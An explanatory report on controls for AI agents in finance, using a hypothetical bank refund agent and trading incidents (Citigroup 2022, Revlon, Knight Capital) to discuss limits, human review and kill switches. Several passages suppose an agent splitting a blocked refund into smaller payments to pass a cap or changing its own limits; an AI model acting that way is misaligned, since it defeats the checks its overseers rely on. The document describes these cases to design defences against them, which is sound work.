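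On the morning of May 2, 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader wanted to sell a $58 million basket of European shares to offset the risk of a client's trade. The order screen had one field for the basket's value and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created a basket of 349 stocks worth $444 billion.

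The trader missed the mistake because a data feed was missing. The trader checked a field that normally showed the number of units multiplied by the index price. Without a price, the system multiplied by minus one and displayed minus 58 million, the number the trader expected to see.

At 8:56 a single pop-up listed 711 warnings, with only the first 18 visible. The PRA counted 65 hard blocks among them, and the trader overrode the rest, which were soft warnings, without scrolling through the list. The hard limits applied to each stock separately and cancelled every order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion.

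| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Cancelled by hard limits in the order system | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected by the trading system on arrival | 7 | $7 billion |
| Passed to the trading algorithm | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended by other controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade when the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

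Citigroup's systems had blocked $255 billion and let $189 billion through. The algorithm began selling in small pieces, on a schedule lasting the rest of the day. At 9:07 the trader looked at a risk screen, saw a large and growing short position in European stocks, and found the error. The trader tried several times to cancel the orders and succeeded at 9:10. By then Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares on exchanges in 13 countries, and it lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the UK fell just over 4% within five minutes of the start of the sale.

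Two monitoring teams could have stopped the sale sooner. One, covering for colleagues on leave, did not escalate 284 alerts about oversized orders. The other used a system that filtered out 226 of the 234 suspension alerts, and sent its first email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the sale. Stopping the sale took about 14 minutes and depended on the trader who had made the mistake. The algorithm's slow schedule did a lot to limit the damage.

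### What the case shows about hard and soft limits

The hard limits removed more than half of the basket's value without relying on anyone's judgement, while the soft limits removed nothing. One soft limit, set at $100 million for the basket's total value, was the check most relevant to the error. It triggered, but it could not display the total without market data, and the trader could dismiss it along with the others. A hard limit that lacks the data it needs should block the action until the data returns.

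The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the basket's total value would have stopped the entire order. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, but nobody had extended it to London. The London desk also had no hard limit on an order's size relative to a stock's average daily trading. Citigroup applied such a limit to orders sent straight to the market, but not to orders sent through its algorithms.

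Even a hard limit can be too loose to help. The $2 billion limit on each stock was more than 30 times the value of the entire $58 million basket the trader meant to sell. Within days, Citigroup cut that limit to $250 million. It also extended New York's $4 billion limit on baskets to London, which would have stopped the $444 billion order. But if a trader typed one extra zero and entered $580 million, the order would still be far below the basket limit. Stopping it would depend on the tighter checks on individual stocks or on someone reading a warning.

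Soft limits are even less useful against an agent. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the EU's national market regulators, recommends requiring traders to take an active step to dismiss a warning, such as re-entering the order's details. This slows a person down and gives them a chance to spot the error. An agent can re-enter the details in a fraction of a second, and it may well repeat the reasoning that produced the mistake. When an agent triggers a soft limit, the warning should go to a person who can intervene.

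### Choosing the level and keeping it there

Recent reviews suggest that most trading firms have the right kinds of limits but don't always manage them well. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) examined ten firms that trade with their own money. All had adequate pre-trade controls, and most adjusted them to the type of algorithm and the assets it traded. Many ran the checks on an internal server, so an order that broke a limit could not leave the firm. But some firms had not clearly defined who was responsible for the controls, and some compliance staff did not fully understand how they worked.

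ESMA and national regulators conducted a wider review in 2024, after the 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms had pre-trade controls, but that their practices often differed and were "not always robust". The FCA's result may have been more favourable partly because it reviewed a small sample of specialist firms whose core business relies on algorithms.

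The briefing is not binding, but it recommends that firms document how they chose each level and support it with quantitative data, taking account of the type of trading, the instrument's liquidity and volatility, and the firm's tolerance for risk. Firms should also count how often each control triggers and use the results when they revise it. They should test a control before they use it, after a major change, and after any event that suggests it has failed. SEC staff similarly expect a broker to be able to show why it chose a threshold and how that threshold meaningfully limits its exposure.

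The refund bank could start by checking its daily cap against its own records. The cap of €200,000 is about 1.7 times a normal day's refunds, which leaves room for a busy day. If the agent reaches the cap every week, employees will get used to raising it. If the agent never comes close, the bank could lower the cap with little effect on its customers.

A well-chosen limit can weaken over time, as happened at Citigroup. One control suspended trading in a stock whose price had moved too far since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, staff raised its threshold from 5% to 15%, and nobody reviewed the change until after the 2022 error. The PRA also found that between January 2020 and February 2021, traders on another desk changed a maximum value for price quotes about 985 times without the required approval. Only 31 of the changes raised the limit, but the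 traders did not know they needed approval.

A limit can also disappear completely. In January 2021 Citigroup's engineers switched off some checks that were also done elsewhere, and a software bug disabled the control against duplicate orders too. In May a client's order set off a loop that sent about 600 orders a second to an exchange. The exchange noticed the abnormal behaviour at 14:27. Citigroup's staff stopped the loop at 14:45, after it had generated more than a million orders. The firm's monitoring team saw no alert because it would have come from the disabled control. A bank can find this kind of fault by regularly sending a test action that the limit should block. It should also keep the settings where the agent cannot change them, since an agent that can change its own limits can exceed them.

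### Splitting one action into several

A cap on each action gives people and agents a reason to split a large action into smaller ones. ESMA does not consider a limit hard if a trader can get around it by slicing a blocked order. Algorithms also slice orders for good reasons, so ESMA expects firms to apply their limits to both the original order and each slice. Firms should also check the running total of the slices, in case a loop sends more than the original order allowed.

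An agent may split an action without intending to evade a control. Suppose the payment system rejects the refund agent's €1,500 payment to settle a complaint. Two payments of €750 would achieve the agent's goal, and both would pass. *AI agents don't have to fail in order to cause major problems* (Galletti, 2026) warns that an agent's unexpected actions in pursuit of its assigned goal can create vulnerabilities that are hard to spot in real time. The bank can prevent such splitting by capping the total refund for each original charge and for each customer over a month.

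Splitting an order to fit under someone else's limit can also cause harm. In 2018 a Citigroup desk had to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, so the orders would cancel out. The exchange rejected both because they exceeded its €20 million limit. Staff split the purchase in two, but only the first part reached the closing auction, and they did not see that the sale had been rejected until the auction was over. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning. When two actions depend on each other, the control point should accept or reject them together.

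### Several agents sharing one account

Suppose the bank runs five copies of the refund agent, all paying from the same account. If each copy has its own caps, the bound for a 15-minute fault that affects all of them rises from €200,000 to €1 million. Applying the caps to the account instead keeps the bound at €200,000 however many copies the bank runs.

The US rule deals with this by requiring aggregate credit and capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker. SEC staff add that a broker with separate control systems for different exchanges has to coordinate them. For the refund agents, this means a single shared counter that must reserve the money for each refund before the payment is approved. Otherwise two agents could both see €1,000 left under the cap and both spend it.

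Coordination is harder when the agents belong to different firms. A customer might have one agent at her bank and another at her broker, both drawing on the same savings. Each firm can enforce its own limit, but neither can see the total, so she would need to set an overall limit on the account that holds the money.

### Harm within every limit

Some errors stay well below every cap. If the refund agent misreads the bank's policy and wrongly pays 5% of its refunds, the bank loses about €6,000 a day. After 30 days the loss is €180,000, close to what a sudden fault could cost in a day, even though every payment was of a normal size and at a normal pace. An agent that refuses valid refunds is even harder to catch with a limit, because it pays out less than usual and so moves further from its caps while customers lose money they are owed.

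ESMA notes that some trading firms use generative AI and other advanced models to produce trading signals that conventional algorithms then act on, often with no human intervention. It tells firms to consider the risks of those signals when they design their controls. A price collar would still stop an order priced far from the market, but a false signal could keep producing reasonably priced orders until the firm reached its exposure limit.

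A bank can narrow the gap with limits on patterns, such as an alert when the share of complaints that end in a refund moves outside its usual range. The alert would probably catch a sudden change in the agent's behaviour, but not errors the agent had made since its first day, because those would be part of the usual range. To find those errors, someone has to check individual refunds against the bank's policy, before or soon after the agent pays them.

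## Deciding which actions run, which wait for a person and which are refused

The refund agent makes 2,000 refunds a day, too many for employees to read each one closely. The bank needs to sort them before the money leaves, so that most go through immediately, some wait for an employee and the system refuses the rest.

On July 3, 2026 MAS published a design for this kind of sorting, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), developed with financial institutions and technology companies. SAFR puts a checkpoint between an agent's decision and its execution. According to Fintech News Singapore, it is for agents that act on their own, for example by initiating payments, submitting trading orders or approving credit applications. Banks in Singapore don't have to follow SAFR, which the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) notes is not regulatory guidance and does not set out supervisory expectations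 or anticipate future ones.

### One refund, step by step

Suppose a customer complains that a hotel charged her card €480 twice, and the agent proposes to refund one charge. Rajah & Tann Asia's *MAS Publishes White Paper for FIs on Developing Safeguards for AI Agents* describes the parts of SAFR that would handle the proposal.

1. **Record.** The agent's proposal goes into a single structured record, the "governance envelope", with what the agent intends to do, why, and the evidence for it. Here that means a €480 refund to the customer's card, a duplicate charge as the reason, and the two card entries as evidence.
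2. **Identity check.** The system matches the proposal to a registered agent before it evaluates anything else. If the agent is not in the registry, the refund goes no further.
3. **Rulebook.** The system retrieves the controls that apply to the action. They can come from the bank's policies, regulation, product rules or a mandate that the user has given.
4. **Decision.** The system compares the proposal with those controls and chooses one of four outcomes: deny, escalate, auto-execute or observe.
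5. **Log.** The system adds the decision to a record that nobody can alter without leaving a trace.

The bank writes the rules itself. For the refund agent, they might produce these results:

| Proposed refund | Rule | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| €12 for a fee charged twice | Small, common and matched to a charge | Auto-execute |
| €15 for a type of fee introduced last week | Small, but the agent has little experience of it | Observe |
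| €480 for a duplicate hotel charge | Above €250 | Escalate |
| €1,400 for a cancelled flight | Above the cap on a single refund | Deny |

"Observe" probably means that the action runs and staff review it afterwards. It suits small refunds, because a mistake costs little and the bank learns how the agent handles an unfamiliar case. It would be a poor choice for a large payment to a stranger, because the money might be gone before anyone reviewed it.

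The agent supplies much of the information in the record, so a checkpoint that relies on that information can repeat the agent's mistakes. An agent that mistakes two separate hotel stays for a duplicate charge will propose the refund and confidently give a wrong reason. The checkpoint should therefore look up both charges in the bank's own systems and ignore the agent's explanation when applying the rules. The explanation is still useful to an employee who reviews the refund.

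According to the law firm Rajah & Tann Asia, institutions have already applied SAFR in three areas. In payments and corporate treasury, agents execute routine transactions within a mandate. In wealth management, they review documents and produce structured assessments for compliance checks. In client engagement, they generate insights about clients and draft material for staff. In the firm's description, only the payment and treasury agents move money themselves. The other two uses show that a bank can apply the same checkpoint to a document as to a payment, although a bad draft is much easier to withdraw than a payment.

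### What an audit log can prove

SAFR's log is append-only, so the system can add entries but cannot edit or delete them. It is also tamper-evident, meaning that changes can be detected. Logs often do this by storing a short code with each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone later changes the €480 to €48, the stored codes no longer match the log. A person who controls the whole log could recalculate the codes, so the bank should regularly give the latest one to someone outside the team, such as its auditor.

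The Financial Stability Board coordinates financial regulators from 24 countries and jurisdictions. Its June 2026 consultation report, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, suggests that firms log an agent's reasoning at each decision point, the data and tools it used, and the outcome, including the agent's own assessment of whether it had succeeded. Staff can then spot an agent that opens more customer records than its task requires.

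GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* also asks for evidence of authority. For the hotel refund, this would include the version of the refund policy in force, the facts the system considered, the rule that sent the refund to an employee and the employee's decision. A bank with only a behavioural log might be able to show that its agent usually follows the policy, but not why it permitted this refund. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, discloses that the company has a prototype of such a system and she has a patent pending. The distinction is useful despite this commercial interest. An auditor investigating a wrong refund needs to know whether the agent supplied a false fact, the policy was bad or the employee made a mistake, because each has a different remedy.

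### Where to put the breakpoints

Payment law has for years used amounts to decide when a payment needs extra checks. In the EU, Delegated Regulation 2018/389 lets payment firms skip the usual two proofs of identity for contactless payments of up to €50 and online payments of up to €30. Firms must ask for both proofs again either after five exempt payments in a row or once those payments total €150 for contactless or €100 online, depending on which test the firm applies. These cumulative limits make it harder for a thief to spend a large sum through small payments.

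For larger online card payments, the EU ties the threshold to the payment firm's record on fraud:

| Largest payment that can skip the extra proof | Highest permitted fraud rate |
|---|---|
| €100 | 0.13% |
| €250 | 0.06% |
| €500 | 0.01% |

The firm must also analyse each payment for signs of risk. If its fraud rate stays above the permitted level for two consecutive quarters, it loses the exemption for that amount. A bank could use the same method for its agents. It might begin with a breakpoint of €50, raise it to €250 after several months with few errors, and lower it automatically if the error rate rises. The breakpoint would then depend on measured results, and a manager could not raise it just because a demonstration was impressive.

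India has a rule even closer to an agent with a mandate. A merchant with a customer's standing instruction could collect payments without fresh authentication up to a limit, which the Reserve Bank of India raised to 15,000 rupees (about $190 at the time) in 2022. The customer had to approve each payment above that limit. Her bank also had to notify her at least 24 hours before a collection, which gave her time to cancel it.

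In these systems the customer approves purchases, which costs the bank little and works well because she knows what she meant to buy. This would not work for refunds, because a customer has no reason to reject money that the bank wrongly offers her. The bank needs its own employees to approve refunds, and usually one person enters a payment and another approves it. Banks generally set their own value thresholds for requiring a second or third approval. The FSB's consultation suggests human approval or dual authorisation for agents' transactions "above a certain value", but doesn't give a figure.

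An amount is easy to check but misses some of the actions that most need review. A €90 refund that the agent sends to an account about to close may be harder to recover than a €900 refund to a long-standing customer. An agent can also make a small mistake about a complaint it has never seen before and repeat it hundreds of times. And a low payment can itself be the harm, if a customer claims €200 and the agent settles the dispute for €20. The bank could therefore combine several breakpoints:

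| Reason to wait | Rule for the refund agent | Refunds caught on a typical day |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | Refund above €250 | 40 |
| Irreversibility | Account due to close within a week | 5 |
| Novelty | Fewer than 50 earlier complaints of this type | 25 |
| Customer harm | Agent offers less than half of what the customer claimed | 30 |

If no refund meets more than one of these conditions, employees review 100 of the 2,000, or 5%. The figures are invented, but a bank could replace them with counts from its own past refunds before switching the agent on. It should also decide what happens when nobody reviews a refund in time. If the system pays automatically after a day, a breakpoint only delays the refunds that employees don't reach by then. The safer default is to hold the payment and tell the customer that a person is still considering the case.

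### How many people the reviews would take

The staff time needed for reviews is the number of actions multiplied by the share that the system escalates and the time each review takes. If agents take 2,000 actions a day and the system escalates 5% of them, reviewing those 100 actions at three minutes each takes 5 hours a day.

| Share escalated | Reviews a day | Hours with one reviewer each | Employees, at six hours of reviewing a day | Hours with two reviewers each |
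|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 5 | 1 | 10 |
| 30% | 600 | 30 | 5 | 60 |
| 100% | 2,000 | 100 | 17 | 200 |

A bank that escalates everything would need 17 people to supervise the agent, which it probably bought to save labour. The more likely mistake is to plan to escalate 5%, hire one reviewer and then add breakpoints after each complaint until the share reaches 30%. The reviewer then has 36 seconds for each refund, which is too little time to compare a complaint with two card entries and the refund policy, so the review becomes weaker even though nobody decided to weaken it.

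Choosing the right refunds to escalate matters more than reviewing a large number of them. Suppose 40 of the day's 2,000 refunds are wrong. A random 5% would contain about two of them. If the breakpoints pick out half of the errors, the reviewer sees 20 in the same five hours. A reviewer who catches 80% of those stops 16, and 24 still go through. A perfect reviewer would stop only four more. If the breakpoints picked out another ten errors, a reviewer who still caught 80% would stop eight more.

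A random sample is still useful because rules can catch only the kinds of error that someone anticipated. Checking a small sample after payment would reveal a long-standing misreading of the bank's policy within days, without delaying any customer.

### How three people approved Citibank's Revlon payment

Citibank administered a loan from a group of lenders to Revlon, the cosmetics company. On August 11, 2020, it meant to send the lenders about $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent them nearly $894 million of its own money, enough to pay off the principal three years early. Judge Jesse Furman's opinion after the trial, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers* (2021), explains how this happened even though the bank required three people to approve the payment.

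Some lenders were leaving the loan that day. The easiest way to record this in Citibank's loan software was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the whole loan, and then divert the principal to an internal "wash account" so that it never left the bank. To divert it, staff had to enter the wash account in three fields, labelled "principal", "front" and "fund". An employee of Wipro, a contractor in India, entered it only in "principal".

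A second Wipro employee checked the entry, and a Citibank manager in Delaware gave the final approval. Like the person who made the entry, both believed that one field was enough. The manager wrote in an email that the principal was "going to wash". At the last step, the software displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, but it did not show how much. Since the interest was supposed to leave, the warning looked normal and the payment went ahead.

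Staff found the error during a routine review the next day. Some lenders returned the money, but others kept about $500 million, arguing that Revlon owed it to them anyway. Furman ruled in their favour in February 2021, and an appeals court overturned his decision in September 2022. The payment could be reversed, but only after two years of litigation, and by then Revlon was bankrupt.

The approvers were competent and followed the procedure, and the amount was far above any plausible threshold for extra review. A fourth approver with the same training would probably have changed nothing. All three looked at the same form with the same mistaken idea of what it did, so the second and third approvals were not independent of the first. A bank would have a similar problem if it used one copy of a language model to approve the work of another copy.

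Citibank meant to send $7.8 million, but its software had calculated transfers of about $900 million. A control that compared those totals would have refused the transaction, even if nobody understood the three fields. The comparison would have had to come after the software turned the form into payments, because the form contained the same entries that misled the approvers. When an agent proposes a payment, the reviewer should likewise see the amount and the receiving account, as calculated by the system that will make the payment, next to what the customer or the bank intended.

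### What experiments show about people who review AI output

Reviewing an agent is harder in one respect than reviewing a colleague, because a good agent is right so often that approval becomes a habit. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) tested this with 181 professional recruiters, who used AI to help assess 44 job applications. Recruiters given a more accurate AI put in less effort and made worse assessments than those given a less accurate one. When a bank improves its agent, its reviewers may therefore become less careful just as the remaining errors become harder to spot.

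*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone. Combining them tended to help when people outperformed the AI, and to hurt when the AI outperformed them. Most of these experiments predate AI agents, and few of the participants were trained reviewers with their jobs at stake, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a bank. The pattern still suggests escalating cases where an employee would do better than the agent. An employee is likely to add more by phoning the hotel, or by noticing that the customer is distressed, than by checking the agent's arithmetic.

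The layout of the task also affects how people review. In an experiment for *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged an error were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. Many approval screens have this fault, because approving a payment takes one click and rejecting it requires filling in a form. Paying participants for accuracy had no consistent effect. The FSB's consultation recommends performance measures that reward careful review, but this result is a reason not to rely on them alone.

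Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) that people relied less on wrong advice when the system made them think before accepting it, for example by asking for their own decision first. Participants liked these designs less. The refund bank could show the reviewer the complaint and the card entries, ask what refund is due, and only then reveal the agent's figure. This would take longer than approving a ready-made answer. If three minutes were no longer enough, the bank would have to escalate fewer refunds or hire more reviewers.

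The bank also needs to find out whether its reviewers notice mistakes. The FSB suggests investigating staff who consistently approve an agent's recommendations without changing them. But a high approval rate may mean either that the reviewer is inattentive or that the agent is good. The bank could tell the difference by adding a few deliberately wrong refunds to the queue, with payment blocked, and counting how many the reviewer catches. Airports test baggage screeners in much the same way, by projecting images of weapons onto scans of harmless bags.

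In one FSB case study, a regional bank uses generative AI to extract figures from small businesses' accounts and draft credit proposals, which cut the time for a preliminary proposal from more than a day to 15 minutes. The tool extracts financial data with "over 80% accuracy", so nearly a fifth of the figures could be wrong. Credit approvers rated more than 70% of its content as valuable reference material, but that rating doesn't measure how many of the wrong figures they find.

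### Whether a person must approve every consequential action

European law gives some support to the view that a person should make decisions that seriously affect someone. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. One exception is when that person explicitly consents, but they can still usually demand that a human intervene. A reviewer who only approves the system's output may not satisfy the law. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides.

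Banks apply the same principle to some of their agents. Sprung's paper, which accompanies GOLDAi's response, describes Amalgamated Bank's pilot of an agent that helps investigate financial crime. The bank said its investigators would still decide whether to file a suspicious activity report. A report can expose an innocent customer to an official inquiry. Approval adds little delay, because an investigator already spends much longer on a case than the few minutes available for a refund.

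The FSB's consultation report doubts that having a person check each action works for agents in general. It warns of "the impracticality of real-time human monitoring of agent decisions as their use scales", and points out that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps and make a mistake in any of them. Its list of common misconceptions about AI includes the belief that human involvement ensures effective oversight. SAFR starts from a similar position, calling traditional oversight of each action "operationally impossible" in a passage quoted in the software vendor Akka's *Industries — Financial Services*.

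Both documents come from bodies that want banks to be able to use agents, and "impossible" is too strong as a general claim. The refund bank could review every refund with 17 people, but it would lose most of the benefit of the agent. If it hired fewer people, their reviews would become a formality. "Impossible" is accurate for payments that a bank must complete in seconds, or for trading orders at hundreds a minute.

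The FSB therefore offers several arrangements. A person can approve every decision, which the FSB considers suitable where accuracy matters more than speed, as with a health insurance claim. Alternatively, a person can step in only when the system raises an alert, or set the agent's limits and leave individual decisions to it. Another AI system can do the routine monitoring, while staff respond to what it finds. GOLDAi objects that an AI monitor judges only whether behaviour looks acceptable and cannot give the bank's permission for an action. The monitor could reasonably add refunds to the reviewer's queue, but it should not be able to release a refund that a rule has held.

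The FSB's final report, published on October 15, calls on firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek human approval, according to The Express Tribune's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). In June the FSB had listed such checkpoints as one of many options. The revisions also added more on agents, but the 12 recommended practices remain voluntary, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

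The final report also drops a suggestion that firms adapt their personnel procedures to treat agents as "synthetic employees". The Chinese news item *FSB警告自主AI风险上升 金融机构须强化人类监督* (中财网, 2026) reports that the FSB instead reminds firms that AI reasons differently from people and may interpret its goals in unexpected ways. This matters for approvals because a manager who has checked a new employee's first hundred refunds can reasonably assume that the employee will query a strange one. An agent with the same record may process the strange refund without querying it, so the rule that stops the refund has to be outside the agent.

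The two positions are compatible if people approve rules as well as individual actions. In another of the FSB's case studies, a large international bank uses an agent to look for new patterns of fraud and propose rules for detecting them. The bank processes millions of payments a day, too many for people to approve individually, so its fraud team reviews every proposed rule before the bank uses it. The agent has helped to write or update three quarters of the bank's rules on card fraud, and the FSB credits it with helping to cut fraud losses by more than 20% in half a year. Other changes may have contributed to that fall, but the case shows that an agent can still be useful when people must approve what it proposes.

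Approving a rule takes more care than approving a payment, because one mistake affects every payment the rule covers. A rule that blocks transfers to a newly popular shop could inconvenience thousands of customers within hours. The fraud team can reduce this risk by checking which of last month's payments the proposed rule would have blocked. The refund bank could run the same check whenever someone proposes changing a breakpoint. It could keep individual approval for refunds that are large, unfamiliar or hard to undo.

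## Stopping one agent or one firm's agents

Suppose the bank renames one of its fees overnight. Customers who don't recognise the new name complain, and the refund agent wrongly refunds them all. Each refund is for €60, matches a real charge and goes to the right account, so it stays within every limit and needs no approval. At 20 refunds a minute, the bank loses €1,200 a minute until someone stops the agent.

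### What a kill switch has to do

A kill switch sounds like a single button, but stopping the refund agent safely takes eight steps:

1. **Detect.** An alert tells staff that refunds of one fee are running at ten times their usual rate.
2. **Decide.** An employee on duty, or a rule written in advance, decides to stop the agent.
3. **Block new actions.** The payment system rejects every new refund from the agent.
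4. **Cancel outstanding actions.** The bank withdraws refunds that the agent has requested but the payment system has not yet paid.
5. **Revoke credentials.** The bank cancels the agent's keys, so that it can no longer open customer records or send emails.
6. **Deal with half-finished work.** Staff look for cases that the agent left midway, such as a customer who has received an email promising a refund that the bank then blocked.
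7. **Start the fallback.** Employees or simpler software take over the complaints.
8. **Restart under control.** A designated person switches the agent back on after staff have corrected the fault and tested the correction, at first with lower limits.

As with limits, the bank's own systems should do the blocking, cancelling and revoking, so that stopping the agent doesn't depend on it obeying an instruction.

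### What the EU requires of trading firms

Article 12 of the EU's algorithmic trading standard, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), requires firms to have a kill switch, which it calls "kill functionality". A firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at any or all of the trading venues it uses. It must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Otherwise, it would have to cancel all its orders to stop one faulty algorithm.

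A firm with several trading systems can stop them all without connecting them to one button. ESMA's *Kill functionality* (2017) explains that a kill function can combine switches and procedures, provided that a single decision by the firm can withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a page from a trading software manual, describes how a user can cancel a subset of orders by account, trader, contract or algorithm. The software asks for confirmation before it acts, which takes a few seconds but makes it less likely that someone in a hurry cancels the wrong orders.

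Article 12 deals only with cancelling orders. The standard covers most of the other steps elsewhere:

| Step | What the EU standard requires |
|---|---|
| Detect | Real-time monitoring, with alerts within five seconds of the event (Article 16) |
| Decide | A policy on the use of the kill function (Article 14) |
| Block new actions | Arrangements for shutting down an algorithm or trading system (Article 14) |
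| Cancel outstanding actions | The kill function (Article 12) |
| Revoke credentials | The ability to withdraw a client's direct access to the market (Article 21) |
| Deal with half-finished work | Arrangements for managing outstanding orders and positions (Article 14) |
| Start the fallback | Continuity plans, including a back-up site where appropriate (Article 14) |
| Restart under control | A designated employee re-enables a system that has hit its limit on repeated executions (Article 15) |

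The five-second requirement applies only to the alert. The firm must then act "as soon as possible", so the slowest part has no deadline. The refund agent could make one or two bad refunds in five seconds, but it could make 200 more while an employee spent ten minutes deciding what to do. In the Citigroup case, the trader needed about three minutes to cancel the orders after finding the error. A bank estimating the stopping time in its loss bound should therefore time its staff as well as its software.

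### Who may press the switch

The Citigroup trader who stopped the sale was also the person who had caused it. The EU standard tries to avoid this reliance on one person. The trader in charge of an algorithm must monitor it, and so must a risk control function that does not report to the trader. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the kill function or be able at all times to reach someone who does.

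In the UK, the PRA's *Algorithm approval process* similarly calls for both manual and automated controls that stop trading or cut off a user's access, and for a person to intervene before trading restarts. The PRA (2018) also expects firms to assign an owner to these controls.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires EU trading venues to be able to cancel a member's unexecuted orders if the member asks and cannot do so itself, if the order book contains erroneous duplicates, or after a suspension. A payment system operator could do the same for a bank that had lost control of its agent.

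The refund agent should be easier to stop than to restart. If it works around the clock, stopping it by mistake for an hour delays about 80 refunds, while hesitating for an hour over the renamed fee could cost €72,000. Any employee on duty should be able to stop the agent without asking a manager, but only a few people should be able to restart it.

The employee may need another company to shut the agent off. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, note that banks generally buy their AI from vendors, who often hold the power to take it offline. They advise banks to check that their contracts authorize the bank to act. A bank that runs its own control point can at least block the agent's payments without waiting for the vendor, though it may still need help to stop the agent from working elsewhere.

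### How to test it

EU trading firms must test once a year whether their controls, including the kill function, can withstand twice the highest volume of messages and trades of the previous six months. The test must not affect live trading. Firms must also review and test their continuity plans every year, and periodically check that staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours.

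The refund bank could run a copy of its agent in a test system, double the agent's usual volume and trigger the fault with the renamed fee. It would measure the time from the first bad refund to the last one the payment system accepted. It should then use the revoked key to try to make a payment and open a customer record, because a switch that blocks payments may leave other access open. An unannounced call at three in the morning would show whether the person on duty knows how to use the switch.

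### How Knight Capital lost $460 million in 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, its software sent millions of orders by mistake, and staff took about 45 minutes to stop it. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back almost ten years.

Knight's order router took "parent" orders and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. Knight stopped using one of the router's functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left it on its servers. A counter stopped Power Peg from sending more child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved that counter to another part of the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

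In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to let its customers join a New York Stock Exchange programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace an old function called Power Peg, and it reused the flag, a setting on an order, that had once activated Power Peg. A technician failed to install the new code on one of the eight servers. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work, and nobody noticed that the eighth server still had Power Peg.

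At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, an internal system began sending a group of employees emails that named the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, staff generally did not read them, and nobody acted on them.

When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending child orders for parent orders it had already filled. Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for over 397 million shares. It ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold short another $3.15 billion.

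Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in one account as the market opened. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account but had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. The account also collected positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their main monitoring screen did not show the limits or give alerts about the firm's exposure, and it became slow and inaccurate during heavy trading.

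Engineers searched for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too. Knight had no procedures for an incident like this. The SEC concluded that staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

Knight lost more than $460 million on the unwanted positions. It also agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges, in the first enforcement action under the market access rule (SEC, 2013).

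### What an earlier stop would have saved

A loss of $460 million over 45 minutes averages about $10.2 million a minute. If the loss had accrued evenly, stopping the router after five minutes would have saved about $409 million.

| Router stopped after | Loss | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $10 million | $450 million |
| 5 minutes | $51 million | $409 million |
| 15 minutes | $153 million | $307 million |
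| 45 minutes | $460 million | None |

The real loss did not accrue evenly, because it depended on the prices at which Knight could exit its positions. The even rate probably understates the benefit of an early stop, because the failed repair spread the fault to more servers and a large position is usually harder to sell without moving the price than a small one.

An automatic stop could have acted much sooner than five minutes. Knight's unwanted positions, counting both purchases and short sales, grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second. At that pace, the account would have passed its $2 million limit within the first second. Even a $200 million limit would have stopped the router after about 80 seconds. A rough limit would therefore have been enough, as long as it could block orders.

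Knight also tried to diagnose the fault before containing it. The AI Consortium, a group of experts that the Bank of England and the FCA convene to discuss AI in finance, has discussed a procedure that could lead to the same mistake. The Bank of England's June *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) describe four steps for handling a failing AI system: identify the type of failure, detect how it shows up in practice, establish the minimum evidence needed to diagnose it, and contain it with controls chosen in advance. These steps are a sensible way to prepare for failures, but during an incident, a bank whose agent is paying out money should contain the failure first and diagnose it afterwards.

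### Why an AI agent is harder to stop

Knight had to stop one router running on eight servers. An AI agent may have just as many copies running, and some agents create sub-agents to handle parts of a task. If a bank stops only the agent that triggered an alert, the others may keep following the same faulty instructions.

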